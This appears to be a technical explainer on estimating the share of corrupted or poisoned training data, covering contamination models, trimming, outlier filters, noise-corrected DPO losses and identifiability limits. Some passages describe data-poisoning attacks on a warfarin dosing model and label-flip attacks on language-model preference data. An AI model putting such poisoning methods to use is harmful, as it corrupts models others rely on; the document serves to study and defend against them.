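# Estimating the share of corrupted training data when it is not known in advance

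## What the contamination rate is and which methods ask for it

The contamination rate of a training set, written ε, is the fraction of its examples that are corrupt: mislabelled, mistyped, or planted by somebody who wants the trained model to go wrong. Statisticians have worked on learning from such data since the 1960s, and many of the methods that they and machine-learning researchers have built need a value for ε before they can run. The person running them rarely has one. (The phrase "data contamination" also refers to test questions leaking into a model's training data, which is a different matter.)

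The problem comes up in predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and lets clots form if it is too low. An international consortium pooled patient records so that researchers could train models to predict the right dose. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, count 59 contributors to the dataset, so one careless or malicious contributor would control about 1.7% of it on average. Müller and his co-authors added 2% of poisoned examples, which are training examples inserted or altered on purpose to change what a model learns. The median error across seven regression models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth.

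A natural defence is to fit a model, discard the records that fit it worst, and fit it again, but someone has to choose how many records to discard. The list of contributors does not settle that number. *Ensemble of machine learning algorithms using the stacked generalization approach* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2018) attributes the same pooled data to 22 research groups, covering 6,256 patients on four continents. If the groups were equal in size, one bad group would make up 4.5% of the data, not 1.7%. Nobody knows whether there are one, three, or quite possibly zero bad groups.

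### Three models of corruption

What "4% corrupt" means depends on how the corruption gets in. The oldest of the standard models comes from the statistician Peter Huber, and Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, write it as a mixture:

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

Under Huber contamination, each data point is drawn independently, from the clean distribution P with probability 1−ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.04, the expected number of bad records is 40, but the standard deviation is about 6, so a particular dataset could easily hold 30 or 50. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out that this model puts no cap on the number of bad records. The adversary, if there is one, picks Q without seeing the clean sample and can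 only add points. Since Q can look just like P, the data alone do not determine ε.

Adversarial contamination, which the literature often calls strong contamination, gives the attacker more. In the definition of Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, nature first produces n clean points. The attacker inspects them, removes up to εn, and puts arbitrary points in their place. If x₁, …, xₙ are the originals and x′₁, …, x′ₙ the points that the learner receives, the constraint is

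$$\#\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\} \le \varepsilon n$$

With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.04, the attacker can replace at most 40 of the 1,000 records and chooses which ones. Removing the 40 patients who needed the highest doses would bias a dosing model without leaving any unusual records in the data. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, found that this kind of removal causes a consistent error that is hard to avoid with any of the estimators they used.

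Random label flips are much tamer. The inputs stay as they were and only the label changes, with a fixed probability:

$$\Pr(\tilde{y} = -y \mid y) = \varepsilon$$

Here y is the true label, +1 or −1, and ỹ is the recorded one. Out of 1,000 labels at a flip rate of 4%, about 40 will be wrong. This is Huber contamination in which Q is P with its labels reversed. The flip rate often differs by class, and then a single overall rate can mislead. For example, if 900 negatives have a flip rate of 2% and 100 positives have a flip rate of 22%, the expected number of wrong labels is 18 + 22 = 40. The overall rate is still 4%, but more than a fifth of the true positives have the wrong label.

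*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares contamination models for one basic task, deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. Under total-variation contamination, the adversary may shift the whole distribution by up to ε, taking probability away as well as adding it. Up to constant factors, the task needs at least as many samples under this model at rate ε as under Huber contamination at ε, and at most as many as under Huber contamination at 2ε. The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. Letting the adversary look at the data first has much less effect, equivalent to an arbitrarily small proportional change in ε. So for this task, an adversary who can replace 4% of the data makes testing at worst about as hard as one who can add 8%, and a rate quoted without its contamination model is uncertain by about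 a factor of 2.

Authors also use the names of contamination models loosely, so the formal assumption is a better guide than the name. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, states Huber's model with a fixed number of bad samples instead of a random one, and writes the rate as η. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, name Huber's model in their abstract, but their formal assumption fixes exactly εN corrupt labels and lets them depend on the data in any way. They describe this assumption as the label-only version of strong contamination.

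### Forty bad points out of how many?

Suppose an attacker adds 40 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones. That is 4% of the clean data, and 40/1,040 = 3.85% of the training set. Both conventions are in use. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, keep them apart: they write α for the ratio of poisoned to clean points, and reserve "poisoning rate" for the share of the whole set. The conversions are

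$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

In what follows ε always means the share of the whole set unless the text says otherwise.

The difference between α and ε is negligible at 4% but grows with the rate. With 250 poisoned points added to 1,000 clean ones, α is 25% and ε is 20%. The trimming procedure from Müller and colleagues keeps N/(1+ε̂) of the N points it receives, where ε̂ is the rate the user assumes. Given 1,250 points and ε̂ = 0.25, it keeps 1,000, the number of clean points. Given ε̂ = 0.20, the correct share of the whole set, it keeps 1,041, of which at least 41 must be poisoned. Müller and colleagues describe the rate as a fraction of the dataset, but their formula is correct only if the rate is a fraction of the clean part.

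Replacing points mostly avoids the ambiguity. If an attacker replaces 40 of 1,000 points, the total stays at 1,000, so the contamination rate is most naturally 4%.

### What each method does with the number

Some methods do not need the contamination rate ε as an input. The standard example is the median, which can be computed without knowing ε. For bell-shaped data with known variance, Kamath gives its error as at most a constant times 1/√n + ε. Because this bound includes ε, using it to state how far off the median might be requires knowing ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) notes that, for robust estimators generally, a user can turn the error bound directly into a confidence set only if they know ε.

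**Trimmed fitting** uses the rate to decide how many points to drop. The TRIM algorithm of Jagielski and colleagues takes the number of attack points, p, as an input. It fits a regression to N − p randomly chosen points, then computes every point's residual, the gap between the recorded value and the model's prediction. It keeps the N − p points with the smallest residuals, refits, and repeats until the loss stops changing. The accompanying theorem bounds the error of the best possible choice of points and model, which the algorithm may not find. On a (1−α) share of the clean data, that solution's squared error is at most 1 + α/(1−α) times the loss of a model trained only on clean data, or 1.25 times when α is 20%. The algorithm and the theorem both assume the correct p, and Müller and colleagues object that an oracle supplied it in the original evaluation.

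The trimmed mean, a simpler related method, sorts the values and removes a fraction τ from each end, so it discards 2τ of them in total. With τ = 0.04 and 1,000 values, it discards 80.

**Outlier filters** use the rate to decide when to stop. Anderson and Phillips describe the best-known design, for data that would form a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction if they were clean. Bad points that drag the mean a long way must also stretch the cloud in some direction. The filter finds the direction of greatest variance and compares that variance with a threshold, which one standard implementation sets at

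$$1 + 3\tau \log(1/\tau)$$

where τ is the assumed corruption. If the variance is above the threshold, the filter removes points far out along that direction and measures again. For τ = 0.04 the threshold is about 1.39; for τ = 0.10 it is about 1.69. A larger assumed rate therefore makes this filter more tolerant, so that it can stop sooner, whereas a larger rate makes a trimmed mean cut more. The same input pushes the two methods in opposite directions. (It is messier still in a variant that scores points in all directions at once, since there τ also sets the step: each round removes a fraction τ/2.) When the data have many dimensions relative to the number of points, sampling noise alone stretches the cloud, and Anderson and Phillips had to add a term of order √(d/n) to the threshold, for d dimensions and n points, before the filters worked.

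**Noise-corrected losses** throw nothing away. They use the flip rate to reweight. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person has marked as better. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each mark has a probability ε of pointing the wrong way, and replace the usual loss L with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

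At ε = 0.04 the weights are 1.043 on the recorded order and −0.043 on the reversed one. These weights cancel the flips on average. The recorded order is right with probability 0.96 and wrong with probability 0.04, so the true loss has an expected weight of (0.96² − 0.04²)/0.92 = 1 and the reversed loss has an expected weight of 0. At ε = 0.3 the weights are 1.75 and −0.75. At ε = 0.5 the labels are wrong half the time and carry no information, and the formula divides by zero. Natarajan and others published a version for classification in 2013, with a separate flip rate for each class. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most, if not all, solutions of this sort require the rates in advance.

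In software, the rate is a setting that is easy to overlook. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, users of this popular library for training language models enter the probability of a wrong preference label as `label_smoothing`, a number between 0 and 0.5. The default of 0 assumes perfect labels. The same setting is used in an older "conservative" loss, which adds ε times the reversed loss, whereas the robust loss subtracts it. Chowdhury and his co-authors treat the rate as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as a range that covers most real annotation noise. Across that range, the size of the weight on the reversed loss in the robust method rises from 0.06 to 0.33. Some newer methods do not require a setting matched to the noise rate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that one fixed recipe outperformed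 its competitors at every injected flip rate tested, from 5% to 30%.

**Anomaly detectors** use the rate to set a threshold. The isolation forest in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, scores every record by how unusual it is. Its `contamination` parameter, "the proportion of outliers in the data set", sets the cutoff without changing the ranking. At a setting of 0.04, the detector will flag about 42 of 1,040 records, even if the data are clean. The default, `auto`, lets the user avoid choosing a number.

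### How much is corrupt, how much to allow for, how much to remove

Since all these inputs go by similar names, it is easy to treat them as one quantity. They answer different questions.

The contamination rate ε is the true share of corrupted data in a dataset, and ε̂ is an estimate of it. Many methods instead require a maximum rate, which ε should not exceed. Anderson and Phillips use separate symbols for the true and maximum rates, and say that the rate given to their algorithms is meant as an upper bound. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022) add that the vast majority of robust algorithms come close to their best accuracy only when the bound is tight, and that tight bounds are not available in practice. A loose bound is easy to supply, since one half is usually high enough, but the looser the bound, the less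 useful it is.

Even someone who knew ε exactly would need to allow for a larger corrupted share, because under Huber contamination each record is corrupted independently with probability ε, so the actual share can exceed ε by chance. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) adapts a trimming routine to this setting by inflating the corruption fraction by a factor of 3/2. For 1,000 records at ε = 0.04, that allows for 60 bad records, a little over three standard deviations above the expected 40, so the actual number will seldom exceed the limit.

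How much data to remove also depends on how well the method can tell bad records from good ones. A perfect method should remove 40 of the 1,040 records, but an imperfect one that removes 40 will discard some good records and keep some bad ones, so the user has to decide which mistake is worse. Some bad records may not be worth removing. Jagielski and colleagues accept that TRIM will keep attack points close to the legitimate data, on the grounds that such points do little harm. Removing a lot of data doesn't protect against corruption if the method favors bad records. Horváth and colleagues tested pruning rules that keep the quarter of a dataset with the highest losses, on the theory that hard examples are the most useful for training. A quarter of the original labels were wrong, but between 77% and 87% of the records the rules kept were corrupt.

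## What the data can and cannot reveal about the rate

Unlimited data and exact knowledge of the distribution of clean records would not be enough to determine the contamination rate. In an invented example, clean warfarin records fall into low, medium and high dose bands with probabilities H = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while the pooled dataset has proportions F = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The dataset has too few low doses and too many high ones, so some records must be corrupt. The table splits 1,000 records into clean and corrupt ones at four assumed contamination rates.

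| Assumed rate | Clean records (low, medium, high) | Corrupt records (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 540, 270, 90 | −40, 30, 110 |
| 16.7% | 500, 250, 83 | 0, 50, 117 |
| 30% | 420, 210, 70 | 80, 90, 130 |
| 100% | 0, 0, 0 | 500, 300, 200 |

A corruption rate of 10% is impossible, because 900 clean records would include 540 low doses and the dataset has only 500. At 16.7%, the clean records account for all 500 low doses, and the rate fits the data exactly if the corrupt records follow the distribution (0, 0.3, 0.7). A rate of 30% also fits exactly if the corrupt records follow (0.267, 0.3, 0.433). So does a rate of 100%, with no clean records and F as the corrupting distribution.

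### Why every larger rate fits

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, give the general argument for a setting in which "novelties" play the part of corrupt records. Write H for the clean distribution (the P of Huber's model) and suppose that

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)H + \varepsilon Q$$

Then for any γ between 0 and 1−ε it is also true that

$$F = (1-\varepsilon-\gamma)H + (\varepsilon+\gamma)Q', \qquad Q' = \frac{\varepsilon Q + \gamma H}{\varepsilon+\gamma}$$

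The second decomposition counts some of the clean data, a fraction γ of the total, as corruption. Q′ is a legitimate probability distribution and F has not changed, so no amount of data drawn from F can distinguish the two decompositions. Raising the corruption rate from 16.7% to 30% in the example means γ = 0.133, so 44% of Q′ is a copy of H.

Maximum likelihood may therefore be unable to single out the rate. Jain, White and colleagues (2016) prove in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* that the possible clean shares fill a whole interval, from zero up to some maximum. They expect the likelihood to be flat across that interval and to fall only above it. In terms of the contamination rate, the likelihood would be flat from some minimum up to 100% and lower for any rate below that minimum.

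The position of the cliff is something the data do determine. If a share κ of the dataset is clean, then clean records alone contribute κh(x) at the point x, and this cannot exceed f(x), the total observed there. (Here f and h are the densities of F and H, or simply the probabilities when there are only a few categories.) The largest possible clean share is therefore

$$\kappa(F|H) = \inf_{x:\,h(x)>0} \frac{f(x)}{h(x)}$$

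and 1 − κ(F|H) is the minimum contamination fraction, the smallest rate that can account for F. The three ratios in the example are 0.833, 1 and 2, so κ is 0.833 and the minimum is 16.7%. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, derive the relation between κ and the true proportion, which in terms of ε becomes

$$1-\kappa(F|H) = \varepsilon\,\bigl[1-\kappa(Q|H)\bigr]$$

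The last factor is the share of the corruption that does not look like clean data. If the true rate in the example is 30%, that share is 55.6%, and 0.3 × 0.556 again gives 16.7%.

The calculation works even when the corrupt records are not outliers. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a single bad record in a region full of good ones will look normal, but many of them will make the region more crowded than it should be. This surplus does not show which records are corrupt. At the minimum rate, 117 of the 200 high-dose records are corrupt, but dose alone does not distinguish them from the other 83.

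The minimum rate also depends on the contamination model. An attacker who can replace records as well as add them could turn H into F by swapping 100 low-dose records for high-dose ones, which is only 10% of the data. Under that model, the minimum is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between F and H, and larger rates also fit the data, as before. The discussion below assumes Huber contamination.

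### Assuming that the corruption hides nothing clean

Getting a single rate out of F and H requires an assumption about Q. The usual one is irreducibility, which means that the corruption contains no hidden share of clean-looking data, or κ(Q|H) = 0. The minimum contamination fraction is then the contamination rate. In the example, irreducibility implies that the corrupting distribution is (0, 0.3, 0.7), which has no low doses, rather than (0.267, 0.3, 0.433). According to Zhu and colleagues, almost all methods for estimating the share of one distribution in a mixture rely on irreducibility or a stricter assumption.

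Irreducibility is a reasonable assumption when the clean process produces some records that the corrupting process never would. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, give the example of handwritten digits, where some people write a 7 so clearly that nobody could take it for another digit. Irreducibility can also hold when the two distributions overlap everywhere. For two bell curves with different centres, it holds as long as the clean curve is at least as wide as the corrupt one.

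Ordinary errors tend to be more spread out than clean data. Suppose that clean values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that corrupt values follow one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 3. The ratio of corrupt to clean density is lowest at the centre, where it is one third, so up to a third of the corrupt distribution can be attributed to clean data. If the true rate is 30%, the minimum contamination fraction is therefore 20%, and an estimator that assumes irreducibility will converge to 20% rather than the true 30% as the amount of data grows.

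Zhu and colleagues describe real cases of this kind. In one, a laboratory has measured the gamma-ray spectrum of caesium-137 and wants to know how much of a field reading comes from caesium. The background radiation is unknown and covers a wider range of energies than the source does, so part of it looks like caesium, and the standard methods count that part as caesium. In another, health officials know the characteristics of people who report a condition and want to know how common such reports will be in a new group. If people everywhere underreport the condition, the non-reporters will include some people of every type found among the reporters.

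*Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) observes that irreducibility cannot be checked either, because a test would require a sample from Q, which is missing. In the paper's illustration, the true clean share is 50% but existing estimators return 70%, which puts contamination at 30% instead of 50%. This error always understates contamination. Even when irreducibility holds, estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly, because the only region free of corruption may be one that the data rarely reach. The stricter anchor set assumption gives a definite rate of convergence by requiring a region that clean data reach with positive probability and corruption never reaches.

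An attacker has good reason to violate all of these assumptions. Defences that discard unusual records tend to leave poisoned examples that resemble clean ones, which also lowers any estimate based on κ. This would hardly matter if the poisoned examples followed H in every respect that the model trains on, because they would then have the same effect as clean data. The danger comes from differences the analyst has not checked. For example, a poisoned record might pair an ordinary dose with a false body weight, and a comparison of doses alone would miss it. Summarising the data more coarsely can lower the minimum contamination fraction but never raise it. Merging the low and medium bands in the example gives H = (0.9, 0.1) and F = (0.8, 0.2), and the minimum drops from 16.7% to 11.1%.

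### What can take the place of irreducibility

Zhu and colleagues show that a little local knowledge is enough. Take any region A that clean data can reach, and let s be the highest probability, anywhere in A, that a record found there is clean. Then

$$1-\varepsilon = s \cdot \inf_{x \in A} \frac{f(x)}{h(x)}$$

Irreducibility is the special case in which A is everything and s = 1. In the example, suppose that an expert can judge only low-dose records and finds that 84% of them are clean. The ratio f/h in that band is 0.833, so the clean share of the whole dataset is 0.84 × 0.833 = 0.70 and the contamination rate is 30%. Any other band would give the same result. In the high-dose band, 35% of records would be clean and the ratio would be 2, which again gives 0.70.

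The expert need not be exact. If they say only that at most 90% of the low-dose records are clean, then at most 450 of the 1,000 records are both low-dose and clean. Low doses make up 60% of clean data, so at most 750 records are clean overall, and the minimum contamination fraction rises from 16.7% to 25%. Zhu and colleagues prove that a cautious bound of this sort never raises the minimum above the true rate, so it can only help. In the caesium problem, physicists get such a bound from what they know about background radiation at certain energies.

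A sample of the corruption itself would also make the rate identifiable. Sanderson and Scott show that samples from both components are enough whenever the two distributions differ. This follows from the relation between ε and κ above, because anyone who knows Q can compute κ(Q|H) and divide to get ε. The approach might suit a data holder who has caught one bad contributor and suspects others, though it assumes that the others corrupt their records in the same way.

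Yao and colleagues try to estimate the rate without extra knowledge. Their method finds a small region where corruption is rarest relative to clean data, reassigns the corrupt records there to the clean side, and estimates the share of this slightly enlarged clean component. In their illustration, the estimated clean share falls from 70% to 51%, close to the true 50%. But the method uses only samples of F and H, which could be identical if the true share were 70%, so it would return 51% in that case too. The method improves the estimate when irreducibility fails, but nobody can check whether it does.

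### A lower limit but no upper limit

So far sampling error has played no part. With a finite dataset, one can still put a lower confidence limit on the contamination rate while assuming nothing about the corruption. For any region S, clean records alone must make up at least (1−ε)H(S) of the data, and rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \frac{F(S)}{H(S)}$$

An analyst who knows H only has to allow for the error in F(S), which is an ordinary proportion. Suppose they decide in advance to look at low doses and find them in 500 of 1,000 records. A one-sided 95% limit puts the underlying proportion at no more than 52.6%, so at least 1 − 0.526/0.6 = 12.3% of the data come from the corrupting distribution. At the same observed proportion, this minimum would be 3% with 100 records and 15.3% with 10,000.

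Blanchard and colleagues prove a version that requires wider margins because H is also known only from a sample and the analyst searches many regions for the most informative one. As the samples grow and the search becomes finer, the limit converges to the minimum contamination fraction. The limit is valid for the true rate whether or not irreducibility holds, and a limit above zero is evidence that some of the data is corrupted.

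The data alone cannot guarantee a useful upper limit on the rate. Data with a true rate of 16.7% can have exactly the same distribution as data with a true rate of 100%. A valid 95% upper limit must equal 100% in at least 95% of samples when the rate is 100%, so it must also do so when the rate is 16.7% and the distribution is the same. If the user assumes a maximum rate ε_max of, say, 40%, the same argument applies with 40% in place of 100%, and the limit is just the number the user assumed. This is a problem because most of the methods in the previous section require an upper bound.

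Irreducibility makes the rate identifiable, but Blanchard and colleagues prove that it still does not give an upper limit on the rate when the data are continuous. For example, suppose corrupt data follow the same distribution as clean data, except that they never fall in a small part of the range where clean data fall one time in a million. The corrupt distribution is irreducible, because clean data sometimes fall where corrupt data never do. A dataset drawn entirely from it is 100% corrupt by definition. Yet 1,000 clean records would all miss that part of the range 99.9% of the time, so a sample of that size almost never distinguishes a wholly corrupt dataset from a wholly clean one. The estimate still converges to the true rate as the sample grows, but a user cannot be sure at any sample size that it is close.

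Data with finitely many categories are an exception because they cannot be divided into arbitrarily small subsets. In the example, which has three dose bands and 1,000 records, assuming irreducibility gives an upper limit of about 21%. If that assumption fails because some of the corruption looks clean, and the true rate is 30%, the limit will almost certainly be too low.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, found the same asymmetry in other properties of an unknown distribution. A statistician can say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally cannot put an upper limit on the number, because a further peak may be too small to show up in the sample. Donoho's procedure collects all the distributions compatible with the sample and takes the smallest value of the property among them. This works for properties that a tiny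 change in the distribution can raise sharply but not lower sharply. The minimum contamination fraction is one of them, because emptying a tiny region of the distribution reduces f/h to zero there and raises the minimum to 100%.

### When the clean distribution is unknown too

Most people who worry about corrupt data do not have H. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) report in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that it is very difficult to record neutron pulses free of gamma rays, even in a controlled laboratory. Instead, the analyst has a family of models, such as "dose is a linear function of age and weight, plus noise", and hopes that the clean data follow one of them.

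Rudas, Clogg and Lindsay (1994), in *A New Index of Fit Based on Mixture Methods*, define the corresponding quantity for tables of counts. Their index π* is the smallest share of the population that one has to set aside for some member of the family ℳ to fit the rest perfectly:

$$\pi^* = \inf\{\pi : F = (1-\pi)M + \pi R,\ M \in \mathcal{M},\ R \text{ arbitrary}\}$$

When the family contains a single model, the mixture index of fit is the minimum contamination fraction. *The mixture index of fit and minimax regression* (Rudas, 1999) extends the index to continuous data and regression.

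If the true clean distribution belongs to the family, π* cannot exceed the contamination rate, and the one-sided logic survives. If it does not, that guarantee is gone, because π* counts the model's own failures as corruption. A formula in the 1994 paper shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that two bell-shaped variables have a correlation of ρ and the analyst's model treats them as independent. Then

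$$\pi^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-|\rho|}{1+|\rho|}}$$

Even when the data contain no bad records, a correlation of 0.1, which many analysts would ignore, gives a π* of 9.5%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 42.3%.

Rudas and colleagues apply the index to the hair and eye colour of 592 people, using a model in which the two are independent. They get 29.8%, with a lower confidence limit of 23.6%. Hair and eye colour are related, so this result is not evidence that a quarter of the records are wrong. Their other example is harder to interpret. For income and number of children in 25,263 cases, again with a model of independence, the index is 10.4%, and they consider a misclassification rate of about 10% reasonable. They may be right, but a weak link between income and family size would produce the same table, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the table alone.

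A richer family of models always gives an equal or lower π*, and a family that can fit any table gives zero. An analyst can therefore obtain a wide range of answers by changing the model. With a rigid model, the analyst will count the model's own errors as corruption, while a very flexible model will fit the corrupted data too and give an estimate of zero.

Even when π* is well defined, it may not determine which records to suspect. In a two-by-two table with counts of 60 and 20 in the first row and 20 and 60 in the second, π* for independence is exactly one third, or about 53 of the 160 records. Setting aside that many records from either the top left or the bottom right cell makes the rest independent, and these two sets of records don't overlap.

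Sampling noise also inflates the index, because a finite sample never fits a model perfectly. Reiczigel, Ispány and colleagues (2018), in *Bias-corrected estimation of the Rudas-Clogg-Lindsay mixture index of fit*, simulated tables with 7 rows and 10 columns in which the true π* was zero. The index averaged 29% with 700 observations and 11% with 7,000. They also found that the lower limits proposed in 1994, which were meant to hold 95% of the time, held only 53% of the time in the worst case. To correct the index, they measure the bias by resampling from both the data and the fitted model, where π* is known to be zero, and interpolate between the two. This correction brings the coverage of the lower limit to between 95% and 98%, and lowers the estimate for hair and eye colour to 26.2%, with a 90% interval from 19.9% to 32.5%. The upper end of that interval limits π* but not the share of bad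 records, because some bad records may fit the model.

Analysts who distrust specific models sometimes assume only that the clean density is smooth. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, study how well one can then estimate its height at a single point. If the corruption is arbitrary and only the contamination rate or only the density's smoothness is unknown, accuracy worsens by just a logarithmic factor. Liu and Gao prove that if both are unknown, no estimator can adapt to both. The difficulty is that a sharp bump in the data may be a feature of a fairly rough clean density, or corruption on top of a smooth one.

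When labels may be wrong in both classes, a range of error rates can fit the same data. Suppose that 20% of the patients recorded as healthy and 70% of those recorded as ill have a certain symptom. If the symptom separates the two groups perfectly, then 20% of the "healthy" labels and 30% of the "ill" labels are wrong. If every label is right, the symptom is an imperfect sign of the illness. The data fit both explanations and a range of others between them. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues show that there is a unique solution if the two error shares add up to less than 1 and the true classes are irreducible, meaning that neither contains a hidden share of the other. This solution has the most label noise the data allow, here 20% and 30%. Irreducibility therefore selects the highest error rates that fit when both classes are unknown, whereas it selects the lowest rate when the clean distribution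 is known. An analyst who wrongly assumes it for two unknown classes will overestimate the label noise.

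## What a wrong estimate does to the trained model

Users can seldom determine the contamination rate from the data, so the estimate they give a training method will usually be too low or too high. Choosing a high estimate for safety works reasonably well for trimming, but doing so when correcting a loss function for flipped labels can produce a worse model than ignoring the flips would.

### Trimming too little and too much

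Take 1,000 numbers. 900 of them are draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 100 all equal 5, so the contamination rate is 10%. An analyst removes the values farthest from zero, the true centre, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the rest. On average the results are:

| Share removed | Corrupt values left | Clean values lost | Mean | Standard deviation |
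|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.48 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

Assuming a rate of 5% leaves half of the corrupt values and about half of the bias in place. More data would not help, since the mean would still be 0.26 with a million records. Assuming 20% does not harm the mean, because the 100 clean values it removes come about equally from the two tails. If the mean is all that matters, overestimating the rate is better than underestimating it.

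The standard deviation, however, comes out too low. Trimming at 20% removes everything beyond about 1.59 in either direction, so the remaining data look less spread out than clean data really are. If the analyst uses this trimmed sample to set an alarm at three standard deviations, the alarm goes off at 2.3 instead of 3 and flags 2% of clean records instead of about 0.3%.

The mean stayed accurate only because the clean data were symmetric. If the 900 clean values were waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, removing the largest 100 would lower the mean to about 0.73.

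The losses also fall unevenly. The 20% cut removes 11% of the clean values overall, but a small group whose values centre on 2 would lose about two thirds of its members. In a dosing dataset, this might be a group of patients who really need unusually high doses. Those who remain would be the ones most like everybody else, so a model trained on them would underestimate the doses the group needs.

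In image classification, trimming tends to remove hard examples. Horváth and colleagues note that keeping the examples with the smallest losses gives the cleanest but least informative subsets, because only easy examples are left. A correctly labelled image near the boundary between two classes can have a high loss, just as a mislabelled one does. To tell the two apart, they briefly train three models and compare how the examples rank by loss in each. A mislabelled image has a high loss in all three, while a boundary image's rank varies between them.

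A training method that favours examples with unstable ranks raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.6 percentage points when labels were noisy and lowered it by 1.2 points when they were clean. It doesn't use an assumed corruption rate, but these results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost by guarding against corruption that isn't there. The method raises expected accuracy if the chance of noisy labels is above about one in three for a 2.6-point gain, or one in nine for a 9.6-point gain.

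Trimming preference data involves a similar trade-off. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who reverses up to K of N comparisons between pairs of answers. The defender knows only K, or an upper bound on it. For the simple class of models the paper analyses, reversing a comparison changes its effect on training by a fixed amount, which depends on how different the two answers are. The defender can compute this amount before training and remove the K comparisons for which it is largest, without trying to identify which ones the attacker reversed.

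Yang and colleagues separately bound two sources of error in this approach. The first is that removing comparisons changes the training objective even if nobody has attacked the data, and the bound on this change grows in proportion to K. The second is the reversed comparisons that remain after the removal. Suppose 200 of 1,000 comparisons have an impact of 2, the other 800 have an impact of 0.5, and the attacker reverses 200. In the worst case, the remaining reversed comparisons shift the average gradient by 0.40 if the defender removes nothing, 0.28 if they remove 100 comparisons, and 0.125 if they remove 200. Removing more than 200 makes both errors worse. At 320, for example, the shift rises to 0.147, because the attacker can still reverse 200 comparisons and fewer correct ones remain to dilute them.

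Many people assume a contamination rate of zero without deciding to. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect on data from a water-treatment testbed. They trained eleven anomaly detectors on records treated as normal, after adding attack records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean ones (10% of the clean records is 9.1% of the whole training set). Detectors that judge a record by its distance from its neighbours or by the density around it got worse the most. Isolation forests, histograms and principal component analysis were relatively robust, probably because a small cluster of attack records gives later attacks some close neighbours but hardly changes a summary of the whole dataset. A detector's accuracy after training on clean data did not predict its robustness to contamination. Ozbek and colleagues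 set the alarm thresholds on uncontaminated validation data, so the damage could be worse where the validation data are also corrupt.

### Correcting for flips at the wrong rate

With a noise-corrected loss, a wrong rate leaves the wrong amount of label noise. Let ε be the true flip rate and c the rate the user assumes. Write L₊ for the loss on the true label and L₋ for the loss on its reverse. With probability 1−ε the recorded label is right, and the corrected loss is

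$$\frac{(1-c)L_+ - cL_-}{1-2c}$$

With probability ε the label is wrong, and L₊ and L₋ change places. Averaging over the two cases, the total weight on L₋ is

$$e = \frac{\varepsilon(1-c) - (1-\varepsilon)c}{1-2c} = \frac{\varepsilon - c}{1-2c}$$

and the weight on L₊ is 1−e. This is exactly the average loss that ordinary training would have on labels with a flip rate of e. One can therefore call e the residual flip rate. It is zero when c = ε.

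Suppose the true rate is 0.2. Assuming 0.1 leaves a residual of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the correction removes a bit more than a third of the noise. Assuming 0.3 leaves a residual of −0.1/0.4 = −0.25, which is twice as large in magnitude, although both guesses are off by 0.1. It is also farther from zero than 0.2, the residual without any correction.

In general, correcting leaves a larger residual than doing nothing once c exceeds

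$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1+2\varepsilon}$$

For a true rate of 0.2 this limit is 0.286, and for a true rate of 0.05 it is 0.091. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a range of 0.05 to 0.2. If the true rate is 0.05 and the user picks 0.2, the residual is −0.25, five times the size of the original noise. With the two values swapped, the residual is 0.167, a slight improvement on 0.2. A user who knows only the range would therefore do better to choose a value near the bottom of it.

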